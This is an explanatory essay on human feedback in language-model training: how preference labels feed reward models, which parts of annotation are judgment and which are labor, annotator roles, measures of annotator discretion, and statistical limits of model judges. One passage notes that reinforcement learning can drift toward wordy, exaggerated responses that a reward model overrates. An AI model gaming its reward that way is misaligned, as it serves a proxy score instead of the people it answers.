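# Separating judgment from labor in the human feedback used to train models

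## How human feedback trains a model, and what judgment and labor mean in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's evaluations of their outputs. A developer shows people two or more responses to the same request, records which one they choose, and fits a second model to predict such choices. The developer then trains the first model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and companies still use it as one part of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The people who supply the evaluations are called annotators, a term that covers anyone a developer pays or asks to rate, compare, correct or write training material.

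Annotators do several kinds of work in one sitting. They count the items in a list to check that it has the five the user wanted, look up a date, and decide how blunt an answer to a frightened person should be. Models can now do much of the counting and looking up. Whether developers can give that work to models and keep people for the rest depends on what each part contributes to the finished model, and therefore on how training uses an annotator's choices.

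### From a pair of responses to a trained model

After its first stage of training, on text from the internet, a language model does little more than continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, which was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to write about an executive order, an online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

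Part of that change comes from imitation. People, or now stronger models, write good responses, and the model trains on them directly. But ideal answers take a long time to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct text to copy. Lambert points out that picking the better of two answers is much easier, as do Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. RLHF relies on that difference in difficulty.

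*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that later versions build on. The team worked at OpenAI with about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT. After an imitation stage, the model generated four to nine responses to each prompt. The responses differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Lambert advises taking responses from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own patterns of phrasing, and labels on another family's text are less useful for correcting them.

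A contractor then ranked the responses, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator chose as better. The label is relative, so if both responses are wrong, it marks the less wrong one.

The labels, on some 33,000 prompts, went into a reward model, which is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. It is usually a language model itself, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has the score a and response B the score b, then

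P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that an annotator chooses A about 73% of the time, since exp(−1) is roughly 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Only gaps count: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score on its own does not measure how good a response is.

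Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the push on the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case.

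The formula doesn't account for why people choose as they do. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1, whether everyone thinks A is better but each person chooses B by mistake 27% of the time, or 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. Liu and colleagues note that the basic model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. A common fix multiplies the gap by a reliability number for each person. With a gap of 1, a reliability of 2 gives an 88% chance of choosing A, and a reliability of 0 gives a 50% chance. This helps with careless annotators but less with the 27 who firmly prefer B, because it still measures everyone against a single ranking. Some researchers therefore fit separate scores for different people or groups.

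Annotators take no part in the last stage. The model writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, none with a human label), the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is only an estimate of what people would choose, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from where it started. Without this penalty, training can favor responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Liu and colleagues list the typical symptoms as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike. Whatever influenced the annotators' original choices, including a stray habit, can therefore affect the model's responses to prompts that no annotator saw.

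Strong results in 2022 made the recipe standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have since simplified and added to the procedure. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. For mathematics and code, developers often use automatic checkers that test whether an answer is right, so no annotator has to judge it. These checkers capture little of tone, safety or helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues regard them as a complement to RLHF.

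### Other kinds of feedback, and labels from models

Annotators also give feedback in forms other than comparisons. In a demonstration, they write the response themselves, as OpenAI's contractors did for many of the prompts in InstructGPT's imitation stage. In a rating, they score a single response, perhaps from 1 to 5, or answer yes-or-no questions about it. A correction is an edit or a written comment on what should have been different. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to grade a response. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt requesting five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its "hard rules" require the response to name exactly five artifacts and to convey a sense of intrigue, which are very different things to check. Users also give feedback, mostly without thinking of it as annotation, when they press a thumbs-up button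 or pick between two answers that a chatbot displays side by side.

Labels can also come from a model judge, a language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare responses in place of a person. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model's labels in place of human ones. The name comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which people wrote a list of principles and a model then picked the better response from each pair according to a principle. People influenced those labels only once, when they worded the principles.

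According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a capable model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise, but not a bias that every label shares.

### One annotation, taken apart

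Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at midnight, frightened because she has taken her evening dose of a common painkiller twice by mistake. She asks whether she is in danger, and the model produces two answers. Answer A states the daily maximum, says she is below it, and describes the signs of liver damage and how long they can take to appear. Answer B states the same maximum, says that this is a common mistake and that she can skip the next dose and go to sleep, and does not mention liver damage.

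The annotator first has to read all this, which includes working out what the woman wants. Ouyang and colleagues warn that annotators didn't write the prompts and may misunderstand what the users meant. But her message is clear enough that most attentive readers would understand it the same way.

The annotator next checks the dose against the package leaflet, a question with a right answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how its models should behave, gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, a mistake in carrying out a task the model has understood. If Answer B had stated the wrong maximum dose, the comparison could have ended here. Another annotator with the same leaflet would have reached the same result, as would a competent model.

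Both figures are right, so the annotator turns to the instructions. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI told its contractors that they should usually rank a more truthful and harmless response above a more helpful one. They could make an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice. Applying this rule takes little more than care. Because the question is medical, the exception does not apply, and truthfulness and harmlessness come before helpfulness.

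That still does not settle which answer is better. Answer B omits something but states nothing false. The same instructions count psychological harm as well as physical harm, so Answer A may do badly on harmlessness by terrifying someone who is in no danger. Answer B may also do badly on it if the user has taken a cold remedy with the same ingredient and does not know what to watch for. The instructions tell the contractor to ask which answer is more likely to harm the user, to mark a tie if that is unclear, to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves, and then to use their "best judgment". Two conscientious people can disagree at this point. A nurse who has seen such patients arrive too late may choose A, and someone who once spent a night in panic over a harmless symptom may choose B. How to weigh accuracy against reassurance is within the annotator's discretion, the room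 to decide that remains when the stated principles conflict or do not settle the case.

Last, the annotator records the choice. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-step scale that ran from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but, as Lambert explains, the training kept only which response they preferred. A slight preference for A and a strong one therefore produce the same label. The label also doesn't record the annotator's reason, so it is the same whether they chose A because B had the dose wrong or because the woman ought to know about her liver. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the reward stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using.

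### Working definitions

Judgment here means the part of feedback that depends on values, knowledge or standing (a position that entitles someone to decide) not already contained in the written instructions. Labor is the part that a model or another person, given the same instructions and information, could supply without making the trained model worse. The woman has standing to decide how much she wants to hear, and the company that answers for the chatbot has standing in a different way. In her case, reading, checking the dose, applying the rule and clicking are labor, and the weighing is judgment. Labor in this sense can be hard and well paid. A specialist may spend all day checking a long calculation that another specialist, or a model, would check with the same result.

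These are working definitions, and most single labels mix judgment and labor. The definition of labor suggests an experiment in which the annotator's contribution is replaced and the model is retrained to see whether it gets worse. But someone must choose how to measure "worse", and a measure that ignores reassurance would make the annotator's weighing of it look like labor. The definitions can also overlap. A pharmacist who knows that another medicine makes a double dose more dangerous uses knowledge outside the instructions, which counts as judgment. If the model learned the same fact in its own training and uses it equally well, the pharmacist's contribution also counts as labor.

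The boundary therefore moves as models improve. Lambert writes that models became usable as judges with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Before that, they were too unreliable to supervise training data, so people had to do even the routine checking.

Developers move the boundary too, by writing longer instructions. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether an output was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this question because it required contractors to speculate too much about how people would use the output. The new questions were narrower, such as whether a response contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. Contractors then had less to decide, because the researchers had already decided what to look for.

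OpenAI's change of priorities is a starker case. Its researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A diligent contractor could have given the same pair of outputs opposite labels a few months apart without changing their mind. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their models as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

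The *Model Spec* carries the same practice much further. OpenAI's overarching goals are, by its own account, too broad to dictate what a model should do when they conflict, so it gives concrete instructions for many such conflicts. It does not want to settle everything this way. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. Where it is unclear how a rule applies, OpenAI refers back to the preamble of the *Model Spec*, which a person or a model then has to interpret.

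Separating judgment from labor can lower costs, because a developer who knows which labels are labor can get them for under a cent each. It can also improve quality, because the developer can put the money and attention saved into the comparisons that need a person. The separation also affects who decides how a model behaves. If a developer mistakes a judgment for labor and gives it to a model judge, whoever trained that judge, or some accident of its training, determines the decision.

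### Measuring agreement

A natural way to look for judgment is to see where annotators disagree. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, was 72.6% among the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for such a complex task.

Two people tossing coins would also agree half the time, however. Cohen's kappa is agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as a share of the most that could remain:

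kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With 73% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.23 divided by 0.50, or 0.46. That is a little under halfway from chance agreement, which scores 0, to perfect agreement, which scores 1. The 50% assumes two options that each annotator picks equally often. OpenAI's contractors could also record ties, so 0.46 illustrates the calculation and is not a measured result for InstructGPT.

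Expected agreement can affect kappa a great deal. Suppose two annotators sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable, and each passes 80%. By chance, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. The same 73% observed agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.16.

Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of contractors without giving them the screening test the first group had passed, which partly measured agreement with the researchers' own labels. The unscreened group agreed with one another more often than the first group did, 77.3% of the time. Annotators can agree because the instructions determine the answer, or because they all reward the same superficial feature. Disagreements that lower kappa by the same amount can also call for opposite responses from a developer. If two annotators differ over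 the painkiller dose, one of them has made an error, and checking the leaflet will show which. If they differ over whether to mention the liver, there may be no error to correct.

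## Conceptual analyses: what an annotator's choice stands for

When two annotators disagree, a developer can call one of them wrong only after deciding what their choices stand for. If the developer wants labels that match its own policy, for example, the medical experience of the nurse who wants the frightened woman to read about liver damage is irrelevant. If it wants the best available medical opinion, the nurse should count for more than most people. If it wants the public's decision, she has one vote like everyone else. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and argues that each requires a different way of recruiting annotators, checking their work and combining their labels.

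### Three roles for an annotator

Under extension, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. The designers should hire people who are likely to reproduce their answers, test them on examples the designers have labeled themselves, and drop those whose labels differ too much. Because all the annotators are aiming at the same target, agreement among them is a good sign, and disagreement is noise that a majority vote can reduce considerably. The designers are free to overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI's researchers used a shared chat room to answer contractors' questions about edge cases and screened applicants with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels.

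Coyne's definitions suggest which roles a model could take over from annotators, although he does not consider the question role by role. They suggest that a model could take over extension, because one that matches the designers' answers as often as a contractor does has done everything the role requires. The designers can check this by labeling a sample themselves. Almost all annotation in this role is then labor, because the only judgment that counts is the designers' own.

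When annotations serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers do not already know. Sometimes this is a fact, such as whether a statement is true. The designers then need people with the relevant expertise and may exclude people without it. Agreement among annotators is again encouraging, and Condorcet's jury theorem justifies majority voting. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. By similar reasoning, a model could replace these annotators wherever it is at least as accurate. But adding more models helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a test in which the combined verdicts of nine leading model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

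Annotators can also give evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether most people would find a joke offensive. For this the developer needs a representative sample, as in a poll, or people with an unusually good sense of public opinion. High agreement is no longer a sign of quality. If 73 of 100 people object to the joke, the finding is 73%, and recording only "offensive" loses most of that information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites work showing that training on merged labels rewards a model as much for a decisive choice when annotators split as when they agreed. A poll also picks up non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the question. A model might predict how opinion divides, and do it well, but the developer could confirm that only by asking people, and would have to ask again as opinions changed.

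Authority gives designers a reason to act, whether or not the annotators have found a correct answer, while evidence gives them a reason to believe something. Coyne compares annotators with authority to a "mini-legislature". He does not think a lone annotator has this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent to it. Agreement is again the wrong test, and how to combine the labels becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, since people who lose one vote may win others, but a minority with very different preferences may have a claim to extra weight.

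If authority comes from who the annotators are, a model cannot hold it, just as a perfect forecast of an election does not put anyone in office. In practice, the line between annotators' authority and a model's predictions is less clear. One of Coyne's two examples of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models every annotator in a dataset and lets a developer choose which groups make up the jury that determines the result, and in what proportion. The method predicts how these jurors would judge new cases, which they never see themselves.

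### Whether paid annotators can have authority

Most annotators work, directly or through a contractor, for the company whose model they help to train. They follow its guidelines, and it can stop giving them work. Coyne considers the objection that people who answer to the designers cannot have independent authority over the designers. He replies that organizations can delegate authority, and can create bodies with authority over the organizations that created them. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies and leave them to decide. Designers could likewise choose the values in question and the voting rule, and then not interfere.

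The reply shows that a company could create such a panel, but not that ordinary annotators belong to one. Members of independent agencies often have legal protection against dismissal, but an annotator who loses her contract when her labels diverge has no comparable protection. Coyne himself calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent, because selecting people for agreement with the designers, training them on worked examples and overriding them all suppress the independence that authority requires. So the objection succeeds against a process like InstructGPT's, but not against a representative panel whose results the company has committed to follow.

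Developers often mix the roles without saying so. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a contractor could wonder whose idea of harmless to use. One might follow company policy and another her own conscience, and Coyne suspects that such confusion explains some of the low agreement in published work. Anthropic's 2022 project on a helpful and harmless assistant let crowdworkers interpret both words for themselves, which suits the evidence role. But Anthropic also ran a chat channel about hard cases, which mixed the researchers' views with the workers'. Coyne is more worried about companies that credit decisions to experts or the public while keeping control. If the model then causes harm, the annotators seem responsible, even though most of the responsibility still lies with the company.

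Coyne's remedy is to split annotation by the kind of question and give each kind its own process. Deciding whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about a fact, while deciding whether a swear word is offensive requires evidence about community standards. A chatbot's tone is largely for the company to decide, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but Coyne treats whether a chatbot should answer it as a matter of authority and democratic legitimacy.

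Splitting the work this way doesn't settle how much each kind of label should count when they favor different responses. Coyne concedes this, but answers that any single reward score already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask which of the three roles should govern the weights. The hardest part of the painkiller comparison therefore passes from the annotator to whoever sets the weights.

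### How much discretion annotators have, and how they use it

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often written principles leave the choice to the annotator. It starts by comparing annotators with judges, who apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw and have to weigh those principles when they conflict. Annotators do something similar with far less supervision. Legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, and other courts can correct them. An annotator makes many small choices without recording a reason, and a deployed model can repeat their effects in millions of conversations. Unlike a judge's discretion, an annotator's also passes through a reward model into a language model and may change on the way.

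To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues take a pair of responses and ask, for each principle separately, which response follows it better, or whether there is no difference. There are three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favors each response.
- Indifference: no principle favors either.

The annotator is unnecessary only when there is a consensus among the principles. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which an annotator chose the other response, excluding pairs on which they had no preference. Supremacy is the share of conflicts between two principles in which the annotator's choice matched the first. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to principles instead of responses, turns the supremacy shares into one priority weight per principle. If annotators side with "avoid harm"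 over "be helpful" in 73% of conflicts, the weight for "avoid harm" is higher by about 1. Discrepancy compares two annotators' rankings of the principles. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and about 50% on average for unrelated ones.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets of human preference labels: 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of principles, so the researchers took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up principles with public input, and had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair followed each principle better.

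In one of the conflicts, a user wanted to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asked whether the user understood how belief in God could be good for the friend, and the other asked how the user wanted to persuade them. "Balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favored the first response, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favored the second. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

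Such conflicts made up 15–20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The table gives results for the human labels, for reward models trained on them, and for language models that Buyl and colleagues prompted to choose between the responses.

| Source of the choices | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with people, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
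|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (overall preference) | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
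| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

On hh-rlhf, annotators went against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed. The annotators never had the text of the principles, so these choices don't fit well with how Buyl and colleagues treat them, as arbitrary use of power, or with how *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them, as misreading or ignoring the text. Some of the choices were surely careless. In others, GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle, or the annotator may have noticed something that none of the 21 principles covers, which would be judgment in the fullest sense. The 28.9% figure does not separate these causes. GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little, since the consensus was its own reading of the principles.

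In the hh-rlhf labels, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked at the top, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech near the bottom, as one would expect from annotators whose task was to avoid harm. But these priorities also need careful interpretation, because the method counts a win for a principle whenever the annotator picks the response it favors, whatever the annotator's reason. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that the reasons behind one label can even conflict.

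These doubts matter less for the comparison between reward models and language models, because both are measured against the same standard. Reward models learned most of the human ordering, with discrepancies of 14–21%, but the language models trained with them did not move any closer to it. Llama-3's discrepancy on hh-rlhf went from 69.0% to 71.2%, well within the margin of error. This suggests that a developer can pay for careful human judgment, capture it in a reward model and still lose it in the last stage of training. However, Buyl and colleagues asked the language models which response was better, and a small model may answer such questions badly even if RLHF has changed what it writes.

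Principles don't conflict on at least 80% of pairs, but that share includes the indifferent pairs, on which the principles give no guidance. Choices on those pairs may be meaningless, or they may reflect a value that nobody wrote down, so the lack of conflict doesn't establish that the whole share is labor.

### Prediction and judgment in economics

Economists have drawn a similar line for other reasons. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap and ask what remains for people to do. In the standard theory of decisions, someone chooses an action x without knowing which state of the world θ is the true one, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

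expected payoff of x = sum over all states θ of P(θ) × u(x, θ)

Prediction supplies the probabilities P(θ). Agrawal and colleagues point out that someone also has to work out the payoffs u(x, θ), which the textbook version takes as given. This work takes time and effort, and they call it judgment. A bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent needs to know how likely fraud is and how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or approve a thief. A scan might show a 33.3% chance that a mass in the liver is malignant, but whether to do a biopsy also depends on how good or bad a biopsy would be if the mass is malignant, if it is benign and if there is no mass.

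The painkiller question fits this scheme. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the woman has also taken a cold remedy with the same ingredient. If she has not, Answer A gives her a sleepless night, which counts as one unit of harm. If she has, Answer B leaves her without the warning signs, which counts as L units. Ignoring everything else, A is better when 0.01 × L is greater than 0.99 × 1, which means L must be above 99. An annotator who thinks a missed overdose is 500 times as bad as a sleepless night chooses A, while one who agrees about the 1% but thinks an overdose is 50 times as bad chooses B. A third annotator who also thinks it is 50 times as bad, but puts the chance at 10%, chooses A.

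The preference label contains neither number. The nurse may choose A because she cares more about missed overdoses, or because she has seen how common they are. Agrawal and colleagues would count only the first reason as judgment. The second is prediction, which a model with good hospital data might do better. Their concept of judgment is therefore narrower than the one defined earlier, which includes any knowledge missing from the instructions.

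When predictions are easier to get, judgment can become more valuable. A prediction lets a person concentrate on the situation they are actually in, instead of thinking through situations that may never arise or falling back on a safe default. This does not always hold, because someone who can quickly work out the payoffs for every situation gains less from a prediction.

In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could work out payoffs, and that this was not a prediction problem. Reward models give reason to doubt that assumption, since they predict which response people will value more, even for prompts that no one has labeled. They can do this only because people made such judgments in the training data, so the assumption holds better for the first thousand labels of a new kind than for the next million. Agrawal and colleagues partly allowed for this by noting that once somebody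 knows the best action for a situation, a programmer can write it into the machine, much as a developer does with detailed annotation guidelines.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) revised the scheme to distinguish payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given situation, from opportunity judgment, which is noticing that something could be improved. They accept that generative AI provides aspects of both. The painkiller comparison cannot record opportunity judgment. An annotator may realize that the best reply would ask the woman whether she has taken anything else, but if neither answer does so, the annotator could record that idea only in a written correction, not in a choice between A and B.

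### The accounts applied to the painkiller question

All these accounts treat the dose as a question of fact. They differ on how to weigh the warning against the reassurance.

The answer under Buyl and colleagues' method depends on the list of principles. If the only principle is "be accurate", the two responses tie, because both state the correct maximum. If the list also includes "warn of possible dangers" and "do not cause needless alarm", the principles conflict. If the only principle is "avoid harm", whoever applies it has to weigh liver damage against a night of terror, since both are harms. If GPT-4o does this and favors Answer B, the method records a consensus, and an annotator who prefers A looks arbitrary. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle can take discretion. A low rate of conflict may therefore only mean that a model has already weighed the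 competing considerations.

The economists' scheme makes that weighing explicit as a number, L, but leaves open whose number it should be. Unlike a bank, which works out its own payoffs, an annotator works them out for a stranger. Hill separates evaluation, which checks something against a criterion, from organizational judgment, which decides which grounds matter, and from authorization, which decides whether those grounds are enough for a person with decision-making authority to act on. He adds that the cost of one can fall without the others becoming cheaper. A model judge can apply a value of L to a million conversations for very little money, but this doesn't settle who was entitled to choose that value.

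Coyne's roles address that question. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate, but evidence is not. The company could therefore choose L and take responsibility for it, or a representative panel could choose it. The nurse's experience doesn't entitle her to decide in either case, although she is still an excellent source of evidence on how often overdoses go unnoticed.

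The choice between company and panel also shows a limit of the retraining test for labor. Suppose a model predicts a panel's votes perfectly, and a developer uses the predictions instead of the panel. The labels and the trained model are identical, so the panel's work counts as labor under the test. But if the panel had authority, the developer has taken a decision away from the people entitled to make it, and we could not discover this by comparing the two trained models.

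## Statistical theory: how far model labels can stand in for human ones

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote gets more accurate as more annotators join it. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right on about 84% of pairs, a majority of nine on 90% and a majority of 25 on 98%. Suppose a model judge labels 1,000 pairs and is right on 90% of them, but is always wrong on the same 100, perhaps because the shorter response is better in all of them and the judge picks the longer one. The judge is more accurate than a majority of five annotators, but a majority vote over 25 of its labels for each pair would still get the same 100 wrong.

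Averaging removes the annotators' mistakes because they are random, but it leaves the judge's mistakes in place because they are shared across its labels. In training, if annotators make occasional mistakes, they still choose the better response most often, and with enough labels the reward model scores it higher. But if every label for a certain type of prompt is wrong in the same way, the reward model learns the mistake, and more labels reinforce it.

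### How much a panel of judges is worth

Developers often ask several different models and take a vote, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same items. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide, the panel is worth roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

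Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine leading models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that had each been labeled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. With independent errors, it would have matched on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

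Human annotators share errors too, and the corresponding figure for them was between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on this dataset and two similar ones. Some of the shared error is shared opinion, because "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. If those people split 55 to 45 on an item, a judge that sides with the 45 counts as wrong.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs in a standard benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Together, the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Greater independence does not ensure greater accuracy either. Adding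 five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

The evidence is less clear on whether judges from different model families help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among three Gemini models (0.40) as among leading models from different companies (0.42). In either case, unanimous agreement among models is weak evidence that a label needs no human review. A developer can find the errors that all the judges share only by comparing some of their labels with a trusted source.

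### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

That comparison can also correct the model's labels. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's responses people would find acceptable. A model judge rates 100,000 responses and passes 80% of them. People and the judge both rate a random sample of 1,000 other responses, of which the judge passes 79% and people pass 71%. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 8 points too high, so the developer subtracts 8 points from 80% and gets 72%.

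This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for averages and several other statistics in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). It requires no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but leaves it right on average. But the human-labeled responses must be representative of the rest. If the developer has people check only the easy ones, the 8-point correction will be wrong for the hard ones.

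The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how much the judge's labels differ from people's within the small sample. If they nearly always match, 1,000 comparisons pin down the correction very closely. If they often differ, the correction is noisy, and it can even make the estimate worse than the 1,000 human labels alone. An improved version therefore gives the judge less weight when it tracks people poorly. With unlimited model labels and this best weighting, n human labels are worth

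n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The square of r is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge accounts for, and people still have to measure the rest. With r = 0.7, 1,000 human labels do the work of about 1,960. With r = 0.5 they do the work of 1,330, and with r = 0.9, of 5,260. Model labels are never quite unlimited, but this matters little. With 10,000 of them and r = 0.7, the figure is still about 1,800.

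High correlation with human labels is harder to achieve than high agreement. If people pass 90% of responses, a judge that passes 90% at random agrees with them 82% of the time, but its labels have zero correlation with theirs and provide no information about them.

Disagreement among people also limits r, however good the judge is. Suppose every pair of responses divides the public 73 to 27, and a judge always picks the response that the majority prefers. It matches a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.46 if the majority favors the first and second response equally often. The 1,000 human labels are then worth about 1,270. The developer doesn't know that the judge is this good and has to find out from labels that each record one person's view. So a model saves the fewest human labels on questions that divide people, which are also where judgment is most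 likely to matter.

### The limit when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates

Developers most want help evaluating their newest model, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that in this case a judge can only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. Let b be the share of the new model's responses that are truly good, and a the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If a is at least 0.5 and no greater than b, then r² is at most 0.5, so by the formula above, the human labels are worth at most twice their number. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, no matter how many model labels it uses.

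An example shows why. If the new model gets 90 of 100 answers right, a judge that is also right 90% of the time makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. In the best case for the developer, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and mistakenly flags ten right ones, so half of its flags are false. This judge has an r² of 0.44, which makes 1,000 human labels worth 1,800. If both the model and the judge improve to 99%, the judge still raises one false flag for every true one. The 1,000 human labels are then worth 1,980, and further improvement in both never raises this above 2,000.

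Using such a judge without any human labels can be much worse, because the judge can rank a better model lower for disagreeing with it more often. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and two new models correctly answer those same questions and some others, for totals of 90% and 95%. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. The first model scores 90%, because it matches the judge on the 80% they both get right and the 10% they both get wrong. The second model matches the judge on the same 80% but on only 5% that they both get wrong, so it scores 85%.

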